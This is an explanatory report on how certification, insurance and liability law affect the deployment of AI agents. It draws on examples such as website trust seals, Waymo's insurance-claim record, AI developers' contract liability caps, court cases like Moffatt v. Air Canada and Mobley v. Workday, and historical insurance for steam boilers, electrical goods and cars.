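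None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were later classed as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This calculation assumes that sites did not change their behaviour over the years. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse members could later exploit because customers were slow to notice. AIUC-1 is now at a similar early stage, with well-known companies holding the certificate, so a strong list of early customers gives little assurance about later ones.

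BBBOnLine's experience suggests that strict checks limit how many sites a certifier can handle. Its evaluators looked at applicants in more detail, and its sites did better, though the difference could still be luck, since 3 were bad when the general rate implied about 7. It had issued only 631 certificates, applicants faced a backlog, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier of AI agents faces a similar choice between thorough checks that could make vendors wait for months and quick checks that could leave buyers with no reason to believe the certificate.

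### A measured safety record

Buyers would need less faith in certifiers if they could see how often a product had caused losses in use. Such records are rare for AI products, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a comparison of insurance claims per mile for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's rates were 88% and 92% lower.

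Waymo helped write the study, but outsiders decide whether to file a claim, so a company can't easily skew this measure in its favor. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance. If good safety evidence ever leads to permits and passengers, this evidence should.

The timing does not support such a simple explanation. California's utilities commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour in August 2023. Waymo and Swiss Re published their first comparison, covering only 3.8 million miles, the next month. Paid rides then grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October, before the larger study appeared. Regulators already had crash reports and passengers had their own experience of the cars, so safety may well have mattered even without the insurance comparison. Ridership also depends on how many cars Waymo runs and in how many cities.

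A bad record had a clearer effect. The commission gave Waymo's rival Cruise the same permission on the same day. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Good safety may therefore do more to prevent a sudden suspension than to speed up a launch.

Vendors of refund agents could copy Waymo's measure by publishing how much money their agents wrongly pay out per 100,000 requests, alongside the same figure for human clerks. This would help a retailer choosing between an agent and its clerks more than a pass mark for the agent alone.

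### Who checks the checker?

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also helps vendors fix their agents before it tests them. Zeltser adds that the vendor chooses its own auditor and decides what counts as the "agent", so a certificate may not cover tools or data that the retailer plans to use. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged confidence in SOC audits.

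The division of labour gives some protection, since Schellman only assesses the companies it audits and does not advise them. AIUC's founders also say that their insurance business gives them a reason to test strictly, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Its chief executive says in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" offer the cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. If they carry nearly all of it, AIUC has more to gain from issuing another certificate than it has to lose from a bad one. The AICPA has its own reputation to protect, but its involvement does not change AIUC's interest in selling insurance.

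Other sellers of assurance face even less scrutiny. A British government study in 2024 counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, of which only 84 were specialists. In a 2025 plan for the industry, the government acknowledged that the quality of these services was unclear. A retailer comparing two British auditors would have trouble telling a careful one from a firm that has only just started advertising AI services. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to build accreditation programmes for auditors, so that somebody independent checks their competence.

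Several American legislatures have considered a stronger form of oversight, in which governments would license auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot under Public Act 26-100 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill succeeded a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. A Californian bill that offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed this year.

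Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in AI Frontiers that developers could shop for the most lenient one. He compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for the business of the companies they rated. More competition among IVOs would make the problem worse, and a legal shield would make a lenient certificate more valuable.

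Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license them and could revoke the licence of any that passed developers too easily. Independence rules could also stop an IVO from selling advice to a developer it certifies. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess the IVOs would hardly need them, but this goes too far, because an agency that retested one certified system in twenty would need far fewer experts than one that tested every system. The risk of a retest would also make every IVO more careful. But the agency would still need some experts as good as the developers' and the political will to revoke a licence.

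To make website seals more reliable, Edelman proposed holding certifiers liable for careless approvals and having regulators publish customers' complaints about certified firms. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a change to any member's practices. Publishing those complaints would have let outsiders check whether that conclusion was plausible.

Weil prefers to give the job to insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. An insurer, with its own money at stake, could hire the same specialists as an IVO, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and refuse to renew if the developer ignored a problem. Weil contributed to AIUC's 2026 report, and AIUC could gain business from such a law, but the argument does not depend on that connection.

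The argument is strongest for harm to outsiders. The retailer wants an honest test of its refund agent because it will pay for wrongful refunds, but it has less reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help criminals attack a hospital. Weil notes that manufacturers pay for tests by Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, and that the system works because buyers are usually the people at risk. Customer demand for AI certificates may therefore produce good evidence about refunds but very little about the harms that worry governments most.

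Mandatory insurance also has weaknesses. Weil accepts that when a disaster would be too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set premiums by company size, and an insurer that did so would judge safety no better than a lenient IVO, even for smaller losses. The requirement could also slow some companies down. If a developer can't afford the premium for what it is doing, it has to change direction. Weil regards that as a success, but the retailer might then wait longer for its agent.

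## Does clearer liability speed deployment or slow it?

AI developers' standard contracts tightly limit their liability to business customers, whatever insurance the law might require. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement sets the cap of twelve months' fees mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the same cap and expressly apply it to negligence and strict product liability.

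Suppose the large retailer in the earlier examples pays $200,000 a year for the model behind its refund agent. If the agent gives away $20 million, the retailer can recover at most 1% of the loss. It may recover nothing, because both contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and a developer's lawyers could argue that overpaid refunds are indirect too. OpenAI also promises only that its services will match their documentation and makes the customer "solely responsible" for checking that the output suits the purpose, so the retailer would first have to find a promise that OpenAI had broken. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but those are hard to prove when the model usually works.

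Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else sues claiming that AI output infringes intellectual property. The cap does not apply to this promise, called an indemnity. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, list six situations in which the indemnity lapses, including when the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. A retailer that edits AI-written product descriptions before publishing them may have given up its protection. According to CSIS, such indemnities exclude bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation and regulatory penalties, among other things.

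For OpenAI's own agent features, the November terms make the user responsible for the agent's actions and for any transactions on the user's behalf. The user must also supervise the agent as closely as the possible consequences require. These terms are clear, and a manager who reads them carefully will learn that the business bears nearly all of the loss, which is a reason to be more cautious about deploying the agent.

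### Claims by people who never signed the contract

A liability cap in a contract does not bind an injured third party. In the best-known AI case of this kind, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to the $812 that CSIS cites.

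Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step, because earlier law already covered liability for pre-programmed tools. The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts, but a retailer would be unwise to expect better treatment. The case made the law a little clearer by confirming that the deployer is liable.

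*Mobley v. Workday* could make vendors pay as well. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday and none of the employers, as Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, recounts. (CSIS presents the case as one in which a deployer becomes the defendant, but the employers were the deployers and Workday was their vendor.)

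In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let Mobley pursue the claim that the software put some groups at a disadvantage, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, acting on their behalf. She reasoned that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that she rejected most of Workday's challenges to the amended claims in June 2026. The case was then still far from a decision on whether the software discriminated.

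Chang would make vendors more liable the more their software influences a decision. A vendor that scores applicants could be liable, while one that supplies only a searchable database would not be. The cost of liability would therefore fall mainly on consequential deployments. A refund agent resembles the scoring software, but Chang's argument rests on the wording of employment statutes and may not extend to refunds. Fellows expects claimants to keep suing employers, so vendor liability may give them a second company to sue without reducing the employer's exposure.

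### Clarity, level and allocation

People who call for "clearer liability" may be referring to how well firms know the rule (clarity), how much a liable firm must pay (level) or which firm must pay (allocation). A change in one can speed deployment while a change in another slows it.

Clearer liability can speed deployment or slow it, depending on who has to pay. Suppose the retailer's agent would save $1 million a year but has a 5% yearly chance of leaking bank details, which would cost customers $30 million. The retailer's lawyers think a court is equally likely to make it pay the whole loss or none of it. Its expected liability is therefore $0.75 million a year, so it deploys the agent and expects to gain $0.25 million. If a court then rules that retailers must pay in full, the expected liability doubles to $1.5 million and the retailer stops the project. A ruling that retailers owe nothing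 would make the project more attractive but leave customers with the loss.

To isolate the effect of clarity, suppose the law instead makes the retailer pay half of any loss. Its expected liability is still $0.75 million, but the worst case falls from $30 million to $15 million, and the standard deviation of its yearly cost drops from about $4.7 million to $3.3 million. In the formula from Tomei and colleagues, λ measures how much a firm dislikes such variation. The retailer would deploy under the unclear rule only if its λ were below about 0.05, and under the clear rule if it were below about 0.08. Clarity therefore changes the decision only for firms whose λ falls between those values.

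Doubt about liability can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose connecting the agent to the payment system would cost the retailer $0.5 million that it can't get back, and a court will rule on a similar case next year. The managers may prefer to wait for the ruling. A clear rule would end the wait, although some firms would then decide against the project.

Who bears liability matters less when the two sides can bargain. The agent with a 2% chance of causing a $20 million loss has an expected loss of $400,000. If the developer were liable, it would need to raise its $200,000 fee by that amount to break even. The retailer would pay the higher fee but no longer face the expected loss, so on average it would be no better or worse off.

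The developer and the retailer can prevent different losses. The developer can fix a fault in the model once for thousands of customers, while only the retailer can set its own daily limit on refunds. They also differ in how much they can pay. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion loss in the earlier example of a defect in a shared model. OpenAI might cover the rest from its own funds, but a start-up that sold refund agents could not pay damages that large, and its customers would bear the loss.

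### The law in December 2026

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who pays, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024 | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for national laws | Makers of software, including AI, pay individuals for injury, damaged private property and destroyed private data, without proof of fault |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | National rules on fault still apply |
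| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | They create duties, not damages, but a breach can help a claimant |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Parliament has passed it, and the government aims for full operation in the second half of 2027 | An authorised company answers for how a self-driving car drives |
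| United States | Congress has passed no general law on AI liability | Courts apply existing federal and state law case by case |

The revised Product Liability Directive makes the largest change. A claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, so a twelve-month cap would not protect it.

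But the directive would do almost nothing for the retailer. It compensates individuals, not companies, and it does not cover purely financial losses such as overpaid refunds. A leak of customers' bank details would mostly fall under privacy law, because the directive covers data only when a product destroys or corrupts it. The directive matters much more to the maker of a health chatbot, because the injuries it covers include medically recognised psychological harm.

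The directive will also clarify liability unevenly. It takes effect through national laws, and an injured person generally can't enforce it against a private company in a country that has missed the deadline for passing one. The old rules continue to govern products already on the market. A developer that sells across Europe may therefore face both sets of rules for years.

The AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in cases outside product liability, such as discrimination. Its withdrawal probably lowers firms' liability by sparing them some lawsuits, but it also leaves them with 27 sets of national rules. The delay to the AI Act likewise gives employers that use hiring software sixteen months without the compliance costs, but makes them wait longer for a legal benchmark of adequate care.

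Britain's law on self-driving cars is the clearest example of deciding in advance who is responsible when one crashes. The person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This should reassure passengers and buyers, but the British law is too new to show how much it helps. A special liability law is evidently not necessary for consequential deployment, since Waymo was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 under Californian permits and ordinary American accident law.

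### What managers did when reminded of the law

Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran the most direct experiment on these questions in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). They surveyed 1,245 managers at American firms with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and transport. Each manager read a short text about AI and then answered questions about the coming year. The control group's text mentioned bias, safety and privacy but no law. The researchers randomly assigned the other managers to read about one of four kinds of legal rule.

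| What the text described | Effect on the number of business processes in which managers would use AI |
|---|---|
| The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI law | Fell by 0.55, about 16% of the average of 3.4 |
| Rules from the regulator of the manager's own industry | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Fell by somewhat more than for the general law, though the two effects were not statistically different |
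| California's privacy law | Fell, but significantly only after adjusting for the characteristics of firms and managers |

The result for existing law is the most relevant to liability. The text told managers that a company could already face claims if it used AI negligently or in hiring decisions. It announced no new duty, but it still made them plan to use AI less. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that managers had underestimated what they might owe and corrected the mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group read a text that told managers exactly what they would have to pay or how to avoid paying it.

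The result for industry rules offers some support for the idea that clarity helps. These rules as a whole had no significant effect, even though managers in health care read about a demanding one, under which the Food and Drug Administration would examine and approve AI products before sale. But the estimate was still negative. The transport version also described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers, so part of the difference could come from a lighter burden.

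Managers who read about the general AI law also raised the share of their AI budget for strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15%. They took most of the money from staff training and purchases of AI software. None of the texts significantly changed the total AI budget, although that measure was noisy because some managers may have answered in thousands of dollars. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. If managers had acted on their answers, they would have used AI in fewer places and thought harder about each one. This is evidence against the broad claim about adoption, though the change would be fairly good for safety.

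The researchers ran the survey in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Managers took about seven minutes to complete it and reported their intentions moments after reading about a legal risk. The effect might fade within a week, or it might be smaller today because managers have already heard about AI lawsuits. The researchers' Brookings article, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, acknowledges that the survey measured intent, not behaviour. It suggests that clearer rules for each sector could encourage firms that are considering AI, and that outside audits could reduce managers' uncertainty. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

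### Newer studies of AI laws

"Do AI Laws Inhibit Innovation?", by William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan of the University of Illinois, finds that American state and city AI laws can reduce innovation, and attributes this largely to inconsistent and uncertain rules. Their companion paper finds that AI laws lowered firms' risk, partly because companies hired executives to watch for harm and ensure compliance. Gies Business summarises both papers in *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025).

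The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It also concerns innovation rather than adoption, and a law could discourage a software company from inventing a new hiring tool while making employers more willing to buy an existing one. Still, the two findings are consistent, because firms seem able to adapt to a rule once they know what it requires, and a patchwork of local laws makes the requirements harder to know.

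Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reach a similar view after reviewing research from several industries. They find mixed evidence on regulation itself and more consistent evidence that uncertainty delays investment. For example, a company with the first medical device of a new type spends about a third longer in the American approval process than companies that follow, and the delay shrinks when the regulator issues objective guidance.

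Their evidence on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, shows that a rule can itself be costly. In a study of 61 countries, profits fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2% at firms with heavy exposure to EU markets after the law took effect. The declines were larger at small technology firms, while large IT providers had no significant decline. In the managers' experiment, planned AI use also fell more at small firms. A clear rule with high fixed costs may therefore suit large deployers and deter small ones.

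The correlation between state AI laws and Google searches for AI tools gives almost no support to the idea that laws encourage deployment. *State Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that states with AI laws have more searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.46. But states with large technology industries probably have both more AI searches and more AI laws. Searches by individuals, such as students, also don't show whether local firms trust AI agents with their money.

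### Liability and innovation before AI

Economists have better data from older industries on how the level of liability affects innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending among American manufacturers. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average firm, liability raised research and development intensity by about 15%. One likely reason is that a company that pays for injuries has a motive to design safer products. The study covers manufacturing before 1993 and measures innovation rather than sales, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that every increase in liability holds technology back.

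Medical implants show what can happen when liability reaches a supplier that earns little from the product. Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon harmed many patients. The implant maker, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon and earned only a few cents per implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily defending them. It and other suppliers then put restrictions on selling to makers of permanent implants.

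*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after these events. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The harm was therefore to companies further down the supply chain, which could no longer count on getting materials. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

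Like DuPont, an AI developer sells one general-purpose product to customers in thousands of lines of business, often for fees far smaller than the harm a customer could cause. OpenAI already states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it bars customers from using its health-care version to analyse medical images. If courts made developers pay for every hospital's mistakes, developers would have reason to enforce such restrictions more strictly or add new ones. But unlike DuPont, which did not design the jaw implant, a developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous answers. Developers also hope to earn a great deal from high-stakes uses, so they would be less willing to abandon those uses than DuPont was to abandon implants.

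An earlier study by the same economists suggests the opposite. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that limits on the liability of American health-care providers were associated with less patenting of medical devices. Doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so inventors have less reason to develop them. Similarly, a retailer that must pay for its AI agent's errors has more reason to buy a safer agent.

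### The vaccine bargain

Childhood vaccines are the strongest case for shielding manufacturers from liability. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court described how lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, DTP, rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in the early 1980s to more than $11 in 1986, and most of the increase was to cover lawsuits.

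Many of the lawsuits alleged that the pertussis component caused permanent brain damage, a link that later research largely failed to support. The makers could do little to prevent claims for harm their product probably had not caused. Viscusi and Moore would expect liability this high to discourage innovation.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988, families have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before they can sue. A tax on each dose funds the programme, which does not require families to prove fault. They can reject the result and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion.

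*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Amy Finkelstein, 2004) studied this law together with two other policies that made particular vaccines more profitable. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. The estimate combines all three policies, so the increase can't all be attributed to the liability shield. A safer pertussis vaccine reached American children in the 1990s, which suggests that the shield did not end work on safety, although the earlier lawsuits may have helped start that work.

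The vaccine shield came with safeguards that AI mostly lacks. The Food and Drug Administration reviews vaccines before sale, a fund pays the injured, and each vaccination also protects other people. A law that protected AI developers from lawsuits without similar safeguards would lower their costs and might bring products to market sooner, but it would also move the losses to deployers and customers. The retailer already bears nearly all of its own loss under the standard contracts, so such a shield would give it no new reason to deploy. Some proposals would protect only developers certified by an independent verification organisation, and their effect would depend largely on how strict the certifier is.

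If developers had to pay for every loss, they would have a strong reason to fix their models, but they might refuse risky customers, as the implant suppliers did. Deployers, who would bear none of the losses, might stop supervising their agents. The historical evidence fits a middle course better. Developers would pay for faults in the model that they could have found and fixed, up to an amount that they or their insurers can afford, and deployers would pay for errors in how they set up and supervised the agent. Courts would still have to decide which kind of fault caused a loss, which could take years.

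Contracts could move in this direction before the law does. Suppose the developer raised its liability cap from one year of the retailer's fees ($200,000) to ten years' fees ($2 million). With a 2% yearly chance of a loss that large, its expected payouts would rise by $36,000 a year, or 18% of the annual fee. The retailer would still bear $18 million of a $20 million loss, but the developer would have a stronger reason to look for the fault. Accepting the higher cap would also signal the developer's confidence in the model, much as a low premium can signal an insurer's confidence.

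## Did insurers help earlier technologies spread, and did they make them safer?

Advocates of AI insurance often appeal to history. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and colleagues, credits Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis and helping the city grow. Two of the paper's three authors founded AIUC. Philadelphia might also have grown without the insurance. If insurance or testing helped a technology spread, it should have come before most people used the technology, and adoption should have been slower where cover was missing. If it made the technology safer, harm should have fallen relative to use, and no other change should explain the fall equally well.

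### Steam boilers

British industry had thousands of high-pressure boilers by the 1840s, more than a decade before anyone there sold boiler insurance, according to the historian Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Owners often ran them recklessly. Some put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in complete charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 486 in the 1850s.

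In 1855 a group of 271 steam users around Manchester set up an association to inspect their boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Its committee refused to offer insurance because it expected insured owners to become careless (moral hazard). But many customers wanted an inspector with money at stake. A company that combined inspection with insurance opened in 1859, and by 1864 the association had lost so much business that it too agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected blew up. This supports the idea that insurance is more convincing than a certificate alone, at least to buyers choosing between inspectors.

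But most owners bought neither. In 1870 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that fewer than 20,000 British boilers were under independent inspection, out of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 in use. Most owners had clearly started using boilers without waiting for an insurer's approval.

Deaths averaged about 71 a year in the 1860s and fewer than 40 a year by the early 1880s, although the use of steam had grown a great deal. Private inspection may have helped, but mild steel, which began to replace weaker wrought iron in 1865, and machine riveting, which became normal in the 1870s, may have helped too. Bartrip also lists better medical care, better-trained workers and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, and finds the decline difficult to explain.

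Insured boilers had a good safety record, but insurance may not have been the cause. Parliament heard that the firms paying for insurance or inspection were the ones with safety-conscious managers, who would have looked after their boilers anyway. This reverse of adverse selection would make insurance look effective even if inspections had no effect. Certification of AI could look effective for the same reason if the most careful vendors get certified first.

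Insurers also had little power over a bad boiler. They could refuse to renew the policy, but the owner could keep using the boiler, sometimes with disastrous results. Some owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and an insurer with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect. A $1 million policy limit creates the same problem for the large retailer's refund agent, which could lose $20 million.

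American steamboat boilers became safer before the country had a boiler insurer. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that passenger travel on the western rivers grew from 31 million miles in 1825 to 1.9 billion in 1860. By their figures, explosions fell 80%, from an average of 0.044 per million person-miles in 1825–29 to 0.009 in 1847–51. One improvement was a better pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked. A federal safety law in 1852 then cut the rate further, to about 0.002 by the late 1850s.

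The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), the first American boiler insurer, opened in 1866. It now belongs to Munich Re, which sells AI cover. HSB says in its own history that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boilers. Brennan's timeline in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates those standards to 1888, 22 years after the company opened. The boiler makers' association adopted them the following year.

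Hartford took inspection seriously. Around the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection. In Hartford's early years, a plant with two boilers might pay $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. If the share was the same then, about $20 of that premium paid for inspection.

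Hartford's records suggest that insured boilers improved. Its inspectors found about 16 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections from 1866 to 1920, but only about 6 per 100 in 1920 alone. These rates are calculated from figures in Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by a Californian boiler-safety official. But steel replaced iron during those years, and Hartford had no matching figures for uninsured boilers. The engineer R. H. Thurston assumed that every uninspected boiler was defective.

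Deaths from boiler explosions rose nationally. Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Cook gives figures of 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year in the early 1900s. The number of boilers also grew, so the risk per boiler could still have fallen.

Public rules came later still in much of the country. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1849, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Celebrate the 75th Anniversary of Boiler Law in Washington*, but Washington's law took effect only in 1952. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) regards a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, as one of the most important spurs to boiler laws. ASME's engineering code appeared in 1915, and an insurance engineer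 sat on the committee that wrote it.

The code may have helped boilers to spread by making the rules uniform. Before it, a manufacturer had to satisfy each state separately, and one official recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. Cook reports that California's largest maker built more boilers in the three years after the state adopted the code than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply, although the state's manufacturers had feared that a national code would let eastern firms take over. This is the best evidence from boilers that assurance speeds adoption, but it concerns a single firm, and the rules took effect in January 1917, so the war could account for much of the growth.

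Railways went without insurance for longer. Fitch noted that locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured, even though they exploded often and sometimes wrecked the whole engine. Explosions became less frequent after federal regulators took control of design and inspection. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) finds that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, but at a high cost. So a dangerous technology could spread, and governments could make it safer, without insurers.

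### Electrical goods

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Fire insurers had a direct interest because they paid for a burnt building whether a candle or a faulty wire started the fire, but they couldn't test every lamp in every building they covered. A manufacturer submits a sample to UL, which tests it against a written standard, and a product that passes can carry UL's mark. Insurers and city electrical inspectors can then ask for marked products instead of repeating the tests.

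The timing fits the advocates' argument better for electricity than for boilers, because UL began testing products before most American homes had electricity. Edison's first commercial power station in New York had opened only twelve years earlier. About 8% of homes had electricity in 1907, and about 68% did by 1930.

But access to power lines, rather than the mark, seems to have decided who adopted electricity. In 1930 about 85% of nonfarm homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms. Farmers could buy the same marked lamps as everyone else, but they lacked power lines because running a line to a remote farm cost far more than connecting another house in a town.

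UL's founding shows only that competing insurers were able to cooperate. UL could still have prevented many fires, but measuring that would require data on electrical fires per appliance, or a comparison between cities that required the UL mark and similar cities that did not.

The UL mark may have worked well partly because a lamp stays the same after it leaves the factory. UL can test one sample and draw conclusions about thousands of copies. An AI agent keeps changing, so its certificate would go out of date much sooner.

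### Cars

In 1927, when the United States already had about 22 million motor vehicles, Massachusetts became the first state to require car owners to have liability insurance. By 1955 the country had more than 60 million vehicles, and Massachusetts was still the only state with such a law. Mass ownership evidently did not depend on compulsory insurance. The case is weaker evidence of how cars would have spread if insurance had been unavailable, because drivers in other states could buy it if they wanted it.

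The law's main purpose was to make sure that drivers could pay the people they injured. It could have made roads safer or more dangerous, since insured drivers may take less care. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia tested this in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), comparing American states from 1970 to 1998, when many introduced compulsory insurance. They found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. This study had a comparison group, unlike most of the history that advocates cite, and its result was evidence against their view. The effect may be smaller for firms that an insurer inspects, because the study concerns individual drivers, whom insurers could seldom monitor on the road.

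Crash ratings are a more promising example. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and in 1995 it began rating how well new cars protect people in a crash. Buyers can compare the ratings, and manufacturers redesign cars to score better. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of this reduction to design changes that the ratings prompted.

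That could well be right, because the ratings measure the part of the car that the manufacturers changed. But federal regulators also tightened their roof-strength rule in 2009. Trout and colleagues describe a cycle in which better designs allow regulators to raise the legal minimum and the IIHS then raises its own standard, so it's difficult to tell how much credit belongs to the ratings and how much to regulation.

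The longer record shows how much happened before the ratings. A table in Langlois and colleagues' paper allows the comparison.

| Period | American car deaths per million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 0.182 |
| 1933–37 | 0.156 |
| 1943–47 | 0.105 |
| 1957 | 0.060 |
| 1967 | 0.055 |
| 1977 | 0.034 |
| 1987 | 0.026 |

The traffic death rate fell by two-thirds before the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) existed and by about 86% before it published its first crash ratings. The decline averaged about 3.5% a year from the mid-1920s to 1957 and about 2.7% over the next thirty years, so the founding of the IIHS did not speed it up. Insurers may have contributed in other ways, but better roads, seat belts and federal vehicle standards are obvious alternative explanations for the decline.

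Ratings also let car buyers see that one model did better than another, which a pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show if both models pass. If AI certifiers published graded results, the vendor with the safer agent would have more to gain from improving it further.

### Cyber insurance

Computers were already widely used when insurers began to separate computer risks from ordinary business cover. A few specialist policies for internet risks appeared in the late 1990s. In 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which has since written the standard AI exclusions, changed its general liability wording so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property. In 2004 it added a specific exclusion for lost or damaged data. Firms that wanted cover for their data increasingly had to buy a separate policy.

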